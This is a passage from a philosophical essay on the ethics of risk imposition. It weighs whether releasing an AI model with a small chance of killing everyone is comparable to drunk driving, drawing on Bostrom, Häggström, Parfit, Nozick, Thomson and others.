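Levitt told HealthDay (2001) that driving five miles drunk endangers others as much as driving 65 miles sober, a comparison that helps show why both writers have a point. Few people think it is wrong to drive 65 miles to a football match. If Husak's opponents say that driving five miles drunk is wrong simply because of the danger, they have to condemn the football fan as well. Under the expected-value test, the two cases differ because the fan has no much safer way of seeing the match, while the drunk driver could avoid twelve-thirteenths of the risk by giving a sober friend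 the keys.

So the drunk driver is a strange benchmark for a firm. His trip is wrong mainly because he could so easily avoid the danger, which is far smaller than the word "reckless" may suggest. The 1% chance of a fatal crash in Häggström's taxi is about 400 times the table's highest estimate for a drunk driver and 20,000 times the lowest. Critics who compare a firm to a drunk driver therefore need to show that the firm could have got most of the same benefit more safely, for example by testing for another six months, but they don't need to show that a disaster is likely.

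### A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone

Suppose that releasing a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. By Levitt and Porter's figures, a ten-mile drunk drive has the same chance of killing somebody, but the expected number of deaths is one-millionth for the drive and 8,000 for the release. At the 2024 rate, drunk drivers in the United States kill about 8,000 people outside their own cars every two and a half years.

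Häggström does this calculation for the release of an AI model and remarks that 8,000 is a lot of corpses for a single product. He does not conclude that the release would be forbidden, and the expected-value test does not imply that either. At the Department of Transportation's value of a life, 8,000 deaths come to about $110 billion. A technology that did more good than that would pass the test, provided that nobody could get the same good at lower risk. That condition is hard to meet when the stakes are this large. If delaying the release for more safety work would halve the risk, it would save 4,000 expected lives, and the firm would need a very good reason not to wait.

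On Derek Parfit's view, a firm could not dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as too small to matter. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he counts ignoring tiny chances among several common mistakes in moral arithmetic. He accepts that we can usually ignore a tiny chance of a minor loss, but not a tiny chance when the stakes are very high or when people will take it many times. His example is a nuclear reactor that could kill a million people. Suppose that on any day, each of its thousand components has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a way that causes this. Engineers who ignored chances of that size would be making a terrible mistake. If they ran ten such reactors, they would take the chance 10,000 times a day, and after 100 days a disaster would be more likely than not.

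This example is persuasive largely because the risk is repeated. Häggström makes the same point about AI models: if each release had a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases. If the chance were one in a million, however, that would take almost 700,000 releases. The case against a single release at that level of risk therefore has to rest on Parfit's other condition, the size of the stakes. This assumes that it makes sense to multiply a very small probability by a very large loss.

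### Objections to multiplying tiny probabilities

Multiplying in this way can lead to absurd advice. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always promise more. If Pascal thinks there is some chance the mugger is telling the truth, and doesn't lower that chance as fast as the promised reward grows, a large enough promise will give handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Someone who always follows expected value therefore seems easy to exploit with extravagant promises.

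The same problem arises with threats. A campaigner could claim that a harmless product has a minute chance of ending the world, and its maker could answer that it has a slightly larger chance of saving it. Neither number would rest on evidence, but together they would outweigh everything else known about the product. By contrast, researchers can check their estimates of the risk of drunk driving against thousands of deaths a year. Häggström takes the worry seriously. He thinks an expected toll of 8,000 deserves great weight, but he isn't willing to call such a risk prohibited based on the calculation alone.

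One solution is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. But it is hard to find a threshold that would excuse the firm without also excusing the drunk driver. If we ignored all chances of one in a million or less, then on Levitt and Porter's figures we would have to ignore the risk of driving ten miles drunk. A threshold would also give people a reason to divide up their risks. A firm that planned a release with a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster could split it into twenty smaller releases, each below the threshold, and leave the total danger about the same.

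A much lower threshold would avoid these problems, but it would not excuse a one-in-a-million risk. Häggström, for example, would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal accident. We hardly need a threshold for a risk that small, because even if eight billion people were at stake, the expected number of deaths would be far less than a trillionth.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" (2024) that every way of weighing tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes has some unpleasant consequence. If you are certain to save a thousand lives and someone offers you a 99.9% chance of saving a billion instead, the swap looks like a clear improvement. Then they offer you a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more, and so on, until you have almost no chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. If every swap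 was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the certainty you started with, which is hard to believe. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the swaps, giving up an enormous possible gain because of a slight drop in probability, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

People who reject the multiplication therefore can't assume that common sense is entirely on their side. Still, the paradox is most troubling for probabilities much smaller than one in a million. Road safety engineers and ordinary drivers deal with one-in-a-million risks all the time, and nobody thinks it is a mistake to wear a seat belt on a short trip. The probability estimate is usually the weaker part of the calculation. If a firm says that the chance of disaster is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is one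 in a thousand, the overall risk is about eleven in a million and the expected death toll is 88,000.

### Counting future generations

If everyone died, there would also be no future people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He believes the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history, most of which may still lie ahead. He thinks most people would consider the difference between peace and the first war greater.

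Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Häggström calculates that if we count them, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected toll of 10 billion lives, instead of the 8,000 we get by counting only people alive today. That toll is larger than the current population, and almost no benefit to the present generation could outweigh it.

The figure of 10¹⁶ is how many people there could be, though, and humanity might die out for some other reason long before then. If there is only a 1% chance that humanity would otherwise reach that total, and we ignore shorter futures, the expected loss falls from 10 billion lives to 100 million. That is still 12,500 times the expected deaths among people alive today, so this correction alone doesn't change the conclusion. Other assumptions raise the expected loss. Some of Bostrom's estimates include people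 living in other galaxies or as computer simulations, and are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. Häggström points out that nobody could make everyday decisions using such numbers. Crossing a street probably has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War.

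Many philosophers object to counting people who would never exist as a loss, whatever the numbers. Jan Narveson held that we should be in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, someone who never comes into existence has not lost anything, and extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people who die. A defender of Parfit can answer that we seem to have reasons concerning people who don't exist yet, since it would be wrong to bury waste that will poison a town in 300 years. But the people in that town will exist and suffer, whereas extinction would leave no future people to suffer, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

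Counting future generations also makes the case less like reckless endangerment. A drunk driver who kills a young woman may prevent the births of her children and their descendants, but nobody counts them among his victims. If we count such people as the firm's victims, we should count them as the driver's too. Endangerment wrongs people by exposing them to danger, and it is doubtful that merely possible people can be exposed to anything.

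Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism, the view that decisions today should give great weight to the far future, but notes that critics such as Karin Kuhlemann and Émile Torres have attacked it. He now thinks that bringing future generations into arguments about AI is an impractical detour. If he is right that an AI system might kill everyone now alive by 2030, people who disagree about the value of the far future can still agree that this would be a disaster. Leaving future people out also makes the result depend much more on the benefits. A medical technology that saved a million lives would easily outweigh an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. Bostrom himself has used a model of life expectancy to weigh the dangers of advanced AI against the years it might add to the lives of people alive today.

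## How much benefit could justify the risk, and to whom it must go

Three drunk drivers each make a trip with a one-in-200,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. One wants to save a $40 taxi fare. Another will earn $1 million if he delivers a parcel before midnight. The third is driving to hospital with a woman who is bleeding to death, and the trip raises her chance of survival by ten percentage points.

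If a life is worth $13.7 million, each trip carries about $70 of expected harm to pedestrians. The man saving the taxi fare fails the expected-value test. The hospital driver passes easily, because the expected gain in lives is 20,000 times the expected loss. The parcel driver also passes easily, provided he has no safer way to deliver on time. Many people will find that hard to accept, because he keeps the whole million while the pedestrians bear the risk and get nothing.

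So we need to know who receives the benefit as well as how large it is. It might go to the person taking the risk, to a third party such as the bleeding woman, or to the people endangered. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The parcel driver meets this test because he could give everyone he passes $100 and still be rich, but the pedestrians' complaint is that he doesn't pay them.

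The hospital driver doesn't compensate the pedestrians either, but few people would hold that against him, perhaps because he is risking human life to save a human life. The pedestrians may also benefit from living in a town where people rush the dying to hospital, since any of them might someday need the same help.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some defenders of advanced AI think building it is like the trip to hospital, except that everyone on the street is also a patient. Bostrom (2026) develops this idea in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Critics such as Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy have compared building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery. A healthy person loses nothing by refusing to play Russian roulette, whereas a patient with severe heart disease who refuses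 an operation still faces a small risk of dying each day, and those risks add up.

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone else alive today will die within decades unless something changes. He thinks superintelligence could change this by curing diseases and reversing ageing. If so, the technology might save the same people it puts at risk.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch goes well, people keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

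(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends on the ratio between the two life expectancies. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also lets life after the launch be better as well as longer, by giving each year a higher weight.

| Life expectancy after success | Each year of life is | Highest risk worth taking |
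|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | as good as now | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years | twice as good | 98.6% |
| 60 years | as good as now | 33.3% |
| 60 years | twice as good | 66.7% |

Even the lowest of these limits is a one-in-three risk, the same as Russian roulette with two bullets in a six-chamber revolver. Bostrom therefore defends taking the risk on the grounds that the people exposed to it already face death, not that the danger is smaller than the critics think.

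The 97% limit also assumes that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as next year. Many people care less about the far future, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 44%. That is still a very high risk, but the drop shows how much of the original result depends on life centuries from now.

### How long to wait

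A heart patient can put off an operation to wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. In Bostrom's later models, delaying the launch involves the same tradeoff. Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose that percentage is 10%. If a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, waiting a year lowers the risk by five percentage points, which is worth more than the 2.5% chance of dying in the meantime. Once the risk has fallen to 10%, another year removes only one percentage point, so waiting no longer pays. It follows from Bostrom's equations that people should stop waiting when the risk falls to

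(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the death rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. In this example the result is about 19%, slightly worse than Russian roulette with one bullet. These are some of the delays that Bostrom calculates:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
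| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays are justified only when the initial risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. A short wait provides most of the benefit if research is very fast, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk hardly changes.

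The assumed annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. This lower rate is consistent with people having 40 years left on average, because most of the deaths come late. Using 0.8% in the formula lowers the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile from 19% to about 6%. Someone facing an initial risk of 20% should then wait several years rather than eight months. So even if we accept Bostrom's approach and count only years of life, the case for an early launch is weaker than his table suggests.

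Other changes to the model can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, adding a 3% discount rate raises it from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero. Bostrom then takes into account that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. This makes the recommended timing more cautious, but not dramatically so.

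In a more elaborate version, researchers learn fastest just after they have built the system, because they can then study it directly. Bostrom supposes, for example, that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. If the system starts with a 20% chance of killing everyone, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 10%. He also considers safety tests, which let developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

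Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly but pause before deploying it widely. He adds that the models don't support any particular policy by themselves. For instance, a badly designed pause could become permanent or drive the work into secret or military programmes.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom says that he considers only the interests of people who already exist. Many of the objections in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concern this restriction. One critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled the whole human future on very slim chances of living forever, and we would probably not be here.

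Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the interests of existing people are all that matters. He sees them as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks they are worth studying separately, as he had earlier done with the interests of future generations. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

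The critic seems right about that, and a little concern for future generations makes a large difference. Another reader rebuilt the model, found a typing error in one of its tables, and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%, and people still expect to live another 1,008 years. But in this model, about a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch.

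Existing people also want things other than long lives for themselves. The researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out in the same discussion that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery analogy went wrong by leaving the patient's own preferences out of the decision.

Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world better. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged in a separate analysis, which he had not yet done. This is a significant gap, because it is odd to tell a grandmother that the gamble is in her interest if she would rather die at 85 than accept a 19% chance that her whole family dies next year.

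Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!*, where he suspects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. A supporter of the model could say that these people are confused about what is good for them. Häggström calls that paternalism, and says he doesn't favour the kind that would offer people radically longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

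Surveys might show that Häggström is wrong about what people would accept. Someone with a terminal illness could well take the gamble, and Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to have excellent health for the rest of it. But the patients were valuing their own lives, so their answers are little evidence of how much danger they would impose on their grandchildren.

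### An average patient

Surgery kills or cures one person, but a launch would affect eight billion people with different amounts of life left. Suppose that a successful launch adds 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's formula, someone with five years left should accept up to an 80% risk of death, because a 20% chance of living 25 years averages out to five years. Someone with 60 years left should accept at most a 25% risk. A launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone would therefore be a good gamble for the first person and a bad one for the second.

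Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way. He thinks those who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also thinks the best date overall moves earlier if we give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend.

But this argument depends on the poor and sick receiving the benefits. If only one survivor in ten lived 1,400 years and the rest lived another 40 as before, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and a risk of up to 77% would still be acceptable under the simple model. Yet anyone who knew they would be among the other nine would bear the risk and gain nothing. They would be in the same position as the pedestrians, and the lucky tenth would be in that of the man with the parcel.

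Bostrom recognises that the citizens of a leading country, or the people who carry out the launch, might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions outside the scope of his paper. One commenter thought they were central, because powerful people might build an AI that serves only them and use it to dominate everyone else forever. That could be worse than death, which the simple model treats as the worst outcome. Another commenter replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines could do all the work better than humans. This is some comfort, but it doesn't show that the powerful would share what the machines produced.

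The model also treats two different outcomes as equivalent. Bostrom notes that x could stand for either the probability that everyone dies or the expected share of humanity that dies. On the second reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people would be just about acceptable if the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. Few people would compare that to surgery. A defender could say that giving everyone the same chance is fairer than sacrificing most people for the rest. That may be true, but average life expectancy doesn't measure fairness.

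### Other treatments

A surgeon who recommends a dangerous operation should first tell the patient whether a safer treatment would work. Several commenters complained that Bostrom mostly compares superintelligence with a world in which people still age and die as they do now. Medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of more limited AI. Some also suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them.

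Bostrom examines what happens if the death rate falls for reasons other than superintelligence. In one version, it drops before the launch to the level he expects superintelligence to achieve, and the best pause becomes longer. For example, if developers could already launch the system today, with an 80% risk of killing everyone, and people discount future years at 3%, the best pause grows from about six years to 18. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a drop is, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the longer delays.

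In the discussion, he agreed that progress in cryonics or in slowing ageing would be a good reason to launch later. He doubted that either would arrive soon, since few people sign up for cryonics and research on ageing has been slow. He also worried that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might happen while people waited. If humanity became safe from these dangers, he thought even the interests of existing people would favour a much slower, more cautious pace.

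The drunk driver's trip was wrong largely because he had safer ways to get home. Similarly, a firm can't justify a catastrophic risk just by pointing out that people are dying of cancer if safer research, or a similar product released two years later, would bring those patients most of the same benefit.

### The Faust parameter

People weigh knowledge, as well as longer life, against the risk of catastrophe. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest risk of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. These include what came before the Big Bang and what the true theory of quantum gravity is. He confessed that his own parameter might be as high as 2%.

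A 2% chance of killing eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths. That seems a very large risk to take for knowledge, even if everyone shares it. Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, is unusually curious. Someone who cares more about seeing her children grow up might accept almost no risk for that knowledge. Both would face the same risk, so they can't each have the level they prefer.

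Häggström interprets the number more broadly, as the extinction risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. He adds that Aaronson hopes AI will save humanity from other threats. This would be a much better justification than curiosity. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, also from 2023, Aaronson gave a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it had a similar or even higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. If AI had a 2% chance of causing extinction and a 3% chance of preventing it, the people exposed to the danger would be safer overall, even if they didn't care about scientific discoveries.

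Aaronson acknowledges that these figures are guesses. The chance of being saved is at least as hard to estimate as the chance of being killed. In a later post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and that the least he could do was update his views.

Häggström declines to name his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the current level of risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

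He also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time, because risks accumulate. If each release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, the chance of extinction after n releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50% at the 35th. The total is the same whether one company makes all 35 releases or several companies make a few each. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

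The risks of different releases might not be independent. If there is a 2% chance that this whole kind of technology is deadly and a 98% chance that it is harmless, the total risk would remain 2% however many versions companies released. But if each new model is more capable than the last, surviving the earlier ones is weak evidence that the next is safe, and the risk may rise with each release.

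A cure for ageing would be an enormous benefit, but humanity needs to discover it only once. If a firm cites that cure to justify a 2% risk on each of 35 releases, it counts the same benefit 35 times. The firm has to justify each release by what it adds to existing systems, which may be a slightly better coding assistant.

### What a firm's profit adds

Profit is a benefit to someone, so an expected-value calculation has to include it. Suppose a customer pays $20 for a service that is worth $50 to her and costs the firm $5 to provide. The customer gains $30 and the firm gains $15, for a total benefit of $45. There is nothing suspicious about the firm's share. Nobody thinks that earning a wage makes it worse for an ambulance driver to drive fast to the hospital.

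One way to check whether the case for a release relies too much on profit is to leave profit out of the calculation. If the benefits to the people at risk still justify the release, the firm can keep its $15. If the release is justified only with the profit included, the firm is like the man with the parcel. If profit counted, a firm expecting to make $200 billion could claim that this outweighed a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which costs about $110 billion at the value of a life used above.

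The customers' $30 isn't enough to show that the risk is justified either, because customers are only some of the people exposed. A product with a billion users would still endanger seven billion people who don't use it. Some benefits, such as a new vaccine or cheaper food, would reach them anyway, but a farmer who has never used a chatbot gets very little from an improved one.

Profit also gives us a reason to distrust the firm's own estimate of the risk. A heart surgeon who will lose her fee to another hospital unless she operates this week may be right that her patient needs the operation now, but he would be wise to get a second opinion. Similarly, a firm that would lose its market during a 1.3-year pause has a strong motive to decide that three months is enough. The firm may add that a less careful rival would launch anyway, but that is a separate defence and doesn't increase the benefits.

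Bostrom lists glory and influence alongside profit as reasons some people might want superintelligence sooner. Häggström suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is driven more by glory and ambition than by commercial incentives. If so, turning Anthropic into a charity would not solve the problem.

Sharing the risk doesn't excuse the people who run such a firm, just as risking his own life doesn't excuse a drunk driver. They might reply that they would hardly take a risk that could kill them and their children unless they thought it worthwhile, and this is a good reason to think they are sincere. But an executive who faces the same 10% chance of death as everyone else, and stands to gain a fortune and a place in history if things go well, may reasonably find the gamble attractive without that making it a good gamble for the farmer.

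## Rights against being put at risk

Under the expected-value test, the man with the parcel is allowed to endanger pedestrians to earn his $1 million. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* explains that, on this approach, a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another, and endangering a stranger for a reward is no different from endangering yourself for it.

The approach also ignores how many people share a danger. Suppose someone has to choose between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who maximises expected utility has to choose the first option, because it has fewer expected deaths (0.9 instead of 1). Many people would rather spread the danger than make one person's death so likely.

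Rights theorists hold that people can object to being harmed even if the benefit to others would outweigh the harm. If people also have a right against being put at risk, the drunk driver and the firm might do the same kind of wrong by violating it. But sober drivers put people at risk too, so the right must have limits, and the comparison depends on whether the firm's conduct violates it.

### Fear and compensation

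Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He asks why we shouldn't let people cross it without consent if they pay the victim enough afterwards to leave him no worse off.

Nozick's main objection to letting people injure others as long as they compensate them is that people would be afraid. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that person lucky. But if a stranger tells him "I might break your arm next month, and I'll give you $2,000 if I do", he will spend the month jumping at noises. The stranger can pay the people whose arms he breaks, but nobody compensates the many others who feared an attack that never came. Nozick adds that some injuries are beyond compensation, that an attacker may turn out to be unable to pay, and that such a system uses people as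 means.

A firm might try to avoid causing fear by hiding its estimate of the danger. Nozick considers a similar scheme, in which attackers bribe their victims to keep quiet, and replies that people would be anxious just from knowing they lived under a system that allowed this. He admits that people who grew up among frequent random attacks might get used to them. Attacking these people would not seem any less wrong, so fear is probably not the most basic reason to forbid it.

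### How small a chance violates a right

A risky act may never actually intrude on anyone's person or property, so Nozick asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights still violates them. One answer is that a risk violates a person's rights only if the expected harm to that person exceeds some limit. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If a harm that is sure to happen can violate rights however small it is, it is hard to see why a risk must reach a minimum size to do so. With a life valued at $13.7 million, a one-in-a-million chance of death is an expected harm of $13.70, far more than the theft of a penny.

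Without a minimum, we get the paralysis problem:

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm.
2. It is always wrong to infringe a right without the holder's consent.
3. Nearly everything people do exposes somebody to some risk without that person's consent.
4. So nearly everything people do is wrong.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast. The toaster might start a fire that kills the man next door, though the chance is tiny, perhaps one in billions. Nobody thinks he has a right against other people making toast.

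The third premise is hard to deny, so most replies reject the first or the second. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) raise a related problem for those who think it especially wrong to do harm. Everyday actions have large, unforeseeable effects in the long run, so this view seems to imply that we should try to do as little as possible.

Nozick has no formula for deciding which risks are acceptable. He lists three things a society can do about a risky activity:

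- forbid it, even if it turns out to hurt nobody;
- permit it if the person who does it compensates anyone who suffers harm;
- permit it if the person who does it compensates everyone exposed to the danger.

He also thinks that people who forbid an activity sometimes owe compensation. If a society stops a man with epilepsy from driving, it should make up for what this costs him, such as taxi fares, because almost everyone else drives and he might never have hurt anyone. But a man who stops someone from playing Russian roulette on him owes the player nothing. A factory's neighbours also owe its owner nothing if they stop him from using an efficient but very dangerous process. The owner loses his most profitable option, but he can still earn a living in other ways, as everyone else does.

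This weakens a firm's complaint about the profits it would lose under a ban. On Nozick's view, the public could forbid the release without compensating the firm for the lost $200 billion. He concedes that a lot depends on how we describe an activity, since using the dangerous process is also a way of earning a living, which nearly everyone does.

### Thomson's alternative

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that we need a right against risk. In "Imposing Risks", she imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. One could object that these claims can't both be true, because she caused the death by turning on the stove.

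In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) discusses a man who clears his land by throwing a log onto the highway. A neighbour who walks there every morning sees it in time and doesn't trip. If the neighbour had a right not to be put at any risk, it seems that a man who was in Hong Kong that day had one too, because he might have changed his plans, flown in and fallen over the log. Thomson would prefer a theory that doesn't give everyone in the universe a complaint about the log.

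Limiting the right to high risks doesn't satisfy her either. The neighbour might have got a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so there is no single harm whose probability we can call high or low. A new technology that might cause anything from a power cut to mass death raises the same difficulty.

Thomson thinks we can condemn both the log-thrower and the Russian roulette player without appealing to a right against risk. The roulette player acts wrongly because he imposes a high risk without justification. The log-thrower acts wrongly mainly because dumping on the highway is illegal, and it is illegal partly because the road would become far more dangerous if everyone could do it.

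Drunk driving looks more like the log case than like Russian roulette. One trip adds little danger, but allowing everyone to drive drunk would add a lot. If this is why the driver acts wrongly, a firm that operates where no law restricts it doesn't do the same kind of wrong. Thomson could still condemn the firm as she condemns the roulette player, but she would first have to show that the risk it imposes is high and unjustified.

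Her explanation also leaves out the person the gun is pointed at. As Smith notes, he would think that the player had violated his rights, not merely that the player ought to have behaved differently. He may use force to stop the game, and the player's enjoyment could never justify playing it. These are usually signs that someone has infringed a right.

### Probability thresholds

The most obvious repair is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. Smith imagines 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. A man picks one at random, spins the cylinder, points it at his neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of death is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold. Yet it still seems right to stop him by force, although nobody would use force to stop a man from making toast.

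A limit on the risk to each person also rewards people for spreading danger among more people. In Smith's version of a well-known example, a landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Dumping it in the pond gives one neighbour a one-in-1,000 chance of harm, while dumping it in the river gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the limit lies between these figures, only dumping in the pond infringes a right. But if the risks downstream are independent, dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

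Most risk thresholds would also permit drunk driving. Suppose a drunk driver passes 1,000 people on a five-mile trip. By Levitt and Porter's figures, he exposes each of them to about a one-in-two-billion chance of death, which may be no more than the risk from a toaster. A threshold low enough to forbid his trip might therefore also forbid using a toaster.

Limits on individual risk face a worse problem when the risk is catastrophic. Suppose a release gives each of eight billion people a one-in-10,000 chance of death. A limit of one in 5,000 would permit it, even though the expected number of deaths is 800,000. If the deaths were independent, about 800,000 people would almost certainly die. If everyone's fate were linked, there would be a one-in-10,000 chance that everyone died, and otherwise nobody would. Any limit on individual risk would either permit both cases or forbid both. Setting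 a lower limit for more serious harms, as Nozick suggests one might, doesn't separate them either, because the harm to each victim is death in both.

The limit on each person's risk would have to be below one in eight billion to keep the expected deaths from a worldwide risk below one, and that brings back the worry about toast. A limit on total expected deaths would avoid this and might be a sensible rule for a government. But it is hard to see how it could be an individual's right, because a woman facing a one-in-10,000 chance of death could then complain if she lived in a large country but not in a small one.

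### Risks that need no explanation

Smith thinks it is a mistake to measure these risks only by probability. If the man with the revolvers killed his neighbour, nobody would ask how it could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and happened to be in the one he fired. If a toaster fire killed the neighbour, people would want to know about the wiring, and why nobody put out the fire. Smith says the death is a normal outcome of firing the revolver but a very abnormal outcome of using the toaster. He proposes that we have a right against acts that could harm us through events that are normal or only slightly abnormal.

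This may explain the difference between drunk and sober driving better than a probability threshold does. When a sober driver hits someone, we ask whether the road was icy or the brakes were faulty, whereas a drunk driver's drinking is usually enough to explain the accident.

By this test, whether the firm infringes anyone's rights depends on whether a disaster would need a special explanation. A disaster would need one if engineers understand the machine well and have fitted several independent safeguards. If they release a system whose behaviour they can't predict and which might do something deadly, they are doing something more like firing one of the revolvers, however many there are. Two firms could therefore have the same estimated chance of causing a disaster, but only one of them would infringe anyone's rights.

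Smith accepts an uncomfortable consequence of his account. Suppose a high fence and trespassing laws keep people away from the river, but so many people live nearby that there is still a 63% chance that somebody will get past the fence and be harmed. If such harm would be abnormal enough for each person, dumping the chemical infringes nobody's rights. Similarly, a firm with good safeguards might infringe no rights even if its expected death toll were enormous. Smith suggests that anyone who finds this hard to accept should say that rights are not all that matters.

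### Qualified rights

Another way to avoid paralysis is to limit the right by what people could reasonably know, or by their reasons for acting. Thomson describes a man who switches on his hall light and, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, sends a small flash of lightning through the house next door. She suggests that he acted wrongly, although he was not at fault. John Oberdiek disagrees. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he thinks we should describe risks using the evidence available to a reasonable person, who has a duty to investigate the facts with reasonable care before acting.

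This excuses the man with the light switch. It also stops a firm from escaping responsibility for a danger by refusing to test for it. But it doesn't solve the whole problem, because a reasonable person knows that toasters sometimes cause fires.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that people have a right that others not expose them to serious risks without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. He therefore considers how general rules about risk would affect people. A general ban on some risks would restrict everyone's freedom too much, while general permission for other risks would leave everyone too unsafe.

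Banning driving or cooking would make ordinary life almost impossible, while banning the release of a technology that could kill everyone would restrict very few people. A firm releasing such a technology therefore has a much weaker claim to freedom of action than a sober driver does. It needs a reason good enough to satisfy the people it endangers.

### A right that good reasons can override

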